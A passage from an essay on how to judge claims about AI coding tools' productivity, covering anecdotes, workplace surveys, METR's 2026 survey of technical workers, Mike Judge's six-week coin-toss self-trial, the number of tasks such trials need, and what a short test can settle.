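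The comparison with medicines is a good reason not to generalize from one person's use. The comparison with psychics applies to advice and to a user's sense of working faster, but not to results the user can check. The user's hopes don't affect whether a calendar shows the right weekday. Bjarnason also argues that AI research is mostly marketing and that the AI boom has biased everyone, so the rational choice is to wait. But if no evidence about AI can be trusted, that includes the evidence of harm he relies on.

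### One person's tasks and everyone else's

People expect a language model that can solve hard equations to add two numbers correctly, as a colleague almost certainly could, but this kind of inference often fails. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people seeing a model get something right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people chose to give them, because a strong model's successes can lead people to trust it with tasks it gets wrong.

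*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises related experiments. In one, management consultants using GPT-4 did worse on a task that was beyond the model's abilities but seemed similar to tasks it did well. All these studies used older models, and newer ones may fail on different tasks. Users still can't assume that tasks that are easy for a person will be easy for a model.

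Two programmers can give opposite reports about an AI coding tool and both be right. In Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, one engineer gave opposite reports himself. In January 2026 he told Newport that Claude Code had cut a week's task to about two days. Months later he wrote again to say that features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, that his boss had threatened to fire him, and that he now wrote most of his code by hand. The first report could still be correct about the time it took to write the code, but it came too early to account for the crashes.

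Newport's readers disagreed in the comments. One had enjoyed using Claude Code on a new project of his own, but had to redo most of the work it did on his employer's very complex insurance software. Another had built several new products with it since the start of the year and said they were all running fine. These accounts are consistent with the finding by He and colleagues that gains were larger in newer projects.

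Long experience doesn't settle the dispute either. Ewerlöf has built with AI for four years and written his own harness, and in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026) he still rejects the claim that coding is solved. Ptacek has plenty of experience too. Willison (2026) quotes the engineer Charity Majors, who says that enthusiasts and sceptics often work in the same teams and thinks neither group is wrong. In her view, the enthusiasts have noticed real leaps in what teams can do, and the sceptics are right to worry about code that arrives faster than engineers can read it.

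### What surveys can and cannot correct

Surveying many users averages out differences between their tasks, but it doesn't correct an error that most of them share. The answers also depend on who is asked. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* describes a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by Section, an AI consulting firm. More than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two-thirds of ordinary employees said it saved them two hours or less. Some executives may be overestimating their savings, but they may also save time by sending AI-written documents to employees who then have to correct them. In that case, an executive's answer could be accurate but still mislead readers about how much time the company saves.

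Survey results also depend on what the survey asks. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with the tool, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour. A company that published only the satisfaction figure could give the impression of a large productivity gain.

Some questions give people no way to report that a tool made them less productive. Wittig and Mailach give the example of asking whether people agree that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may mean that the tool made no difference or that it made things worse. In the studies they reviewed, 71% of the results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. The comparison is rough because the two groups of results come from different studies and tasks.

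### METR's survey: speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about how valuable respondents, their teams or their managers would find the work, and the median reported gains were between 1.4 and 2 times.

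Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, where AI makes no difference. In the other four hours, she has AI build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. The same output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that she worked 3.9 times as fast (156 ÷ 40). But she would never have spent 120 hours on that website. If it is worth as much to her as six hours of her usual work, her week was worth 42 hours of usual work instead of 40, a gain of 5%.

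Speed can also understate value. AI might enable someone to start a valuable project she had put off for years, a benefit Ptacek stresses in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Thomas Ptacek* (2025). METR expects speed to overstate value more often than not, though it was surprised that the gap in its survey wasn't larger.

A large gain on one kind of task can be mistaken for a gain on all work. *Why Are We Still So Skeptical About LLMs?* (2025) reports getting things done "10x faster" and gives small scripts as the example. If such scripts take two hours of a 40-hour week, doing them ten times as fast saves 1.8 hours, enough for about 5% more work.

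METR warns that its results "are not necessarily grounded in reality". Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. The answers to different questions were broadly consistent, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have given that trial too much weight.

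Seven respondents gave a figure of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions, so METR looked at their answers more closely. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

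None of this shows that the median is too high. METR considers averages of this size plausible, and most of the experiments that found smaller gains used older tools. METR recommends that AI companies also survey managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than people assessing their own work.

### Mike Judge tosses a coin

Mike Judge told someone that AI made him about 25% faster, but began to doubt it a week later when he read about METR's 2025 trial. Before he looked for missing apps, he ran a similar trial on himself for six weeks. For each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand, tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed the work.

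Judge was slower with AI by a median of 21%, but the result was not statistically significant. He calculated that he would need four more months of data to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. He ruled out a large gain, reasoning that if AI had doubled his speed, the difference would already have been clear.

As in METR's trial, the coin kept him from using AI only on the easy tasks, and he could compare how long each task took with his forecast. A task he expected to take two hours that took three has a ratio of 1.5, and he could compare the ratios with and without AI even though the tasks differed in size.

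A private trial needs many tasks because these ratios vary so much. One fault turns out to be a typing error and the next takes all day, with or without AI. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold, the number of tasks needed is roughly

N = 31.4 × (s ÷ ln r)²

r is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the ratios. The factor 31.4 is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If about two-thirds of tasks take between half and twice as long as forecast, s is about 0.7, which gives these totals.

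| True effect of AI | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Halves the time | About 32 |
| Cuts the time by a third | About 94 |
| Adds 21% to the time | About 420 |
| Adds 10% to the time | About 1,700 |

One task per working day would give 30 tasks in six weeks. That is almost enough to detect a doubling of speed but not nearly enough to detect a 21% slowdown, which fits what Judge found. Four more months would have given him nearly four times as much data and halved his margin of error.

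Judge wrote that 21% was "exactly in line" with METR's 19%. The agreement means little, because his data were also compatible with no effect or a modest gain. He knew METR's result before he started and always knew when he was using AI, so his expectations could have affected how hard he worked. He ended his essay by telling developers to "trust your gut" if the tools seem to slow them down, though his own sense of being 25% faster had turned out to be unreliable.

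Anyone who repeats the trial should record abandoned tasks, count the time spent checking and correcting the AI's work, and decide in advance how many tasks to do. If they check the result every evening and stop as soon as it looks significant, they are much more likely to find an effect that isn't there. If the trial takes several months, new models will come out before it ends. Ten colleagues who pooled their tasks could finish in a tenth of the time, but the result would be an average for the group.

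### What a short test can settle

The club's programmer might spend an afternoon testing the calendar model on 20 faults. The table shows what she could learn about several claims.

| Claim | What her afternoon can show |
|---|---|
| It can repair this fault | She can settle this by checking the patch |
| It never gets leap years wrong | One mistake refutes this, but 20 correct answers don't prove it |
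| It can't repair faults spread over several files | One success refutes this, but failures only make it more likely |
| It repairs three in four such faults | If it repairs 15 of the 20, the true rate is probably between 50% and 90% |
| It saves engineers a fifth of their time | Almost nothing, because this takes hundreds of timed tasks |
| It helps companies earn more | Nothing |

A reader who doesn't want to run such a test can still question someone who has. Suppose an engineer reports that the model took ten minutes to repair a fault that would have taken her a day. The reader should ask which version she used, with what harness and settings, and on what date, because "I used Claude" could refer to models released years apart. The reader should also ask how she estimated that the repair would take her a day, and whether she wrote the estimate down before she saw the model's repair.

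With the exact prompts, other people can try the same request and see whether small changes in wording alter the result. Readers also need to know about every attempt, including those the user gave up on, because a repair that took ten minutes on the sixth try may have taken an hour in all. One of the programmers Ludicity consulted advised people to "be ready to try repeatedly".

The full transcript shows how much the user contributed. Nat Bennett, another programmer Ludicity quotes, said that AI had fixed the biggest performance problem in an application after "a couple of sentences from me". Bennett added that they "already kind of knew how to solve" the problem, and that the AI had made "an insane decision" about error handling at the same time. Someone who heard only about the repair would have missed both details. If an employer won't let the engineer share her transcript, she can repeat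 the test on a fault in a public project and publish that transcript instead.
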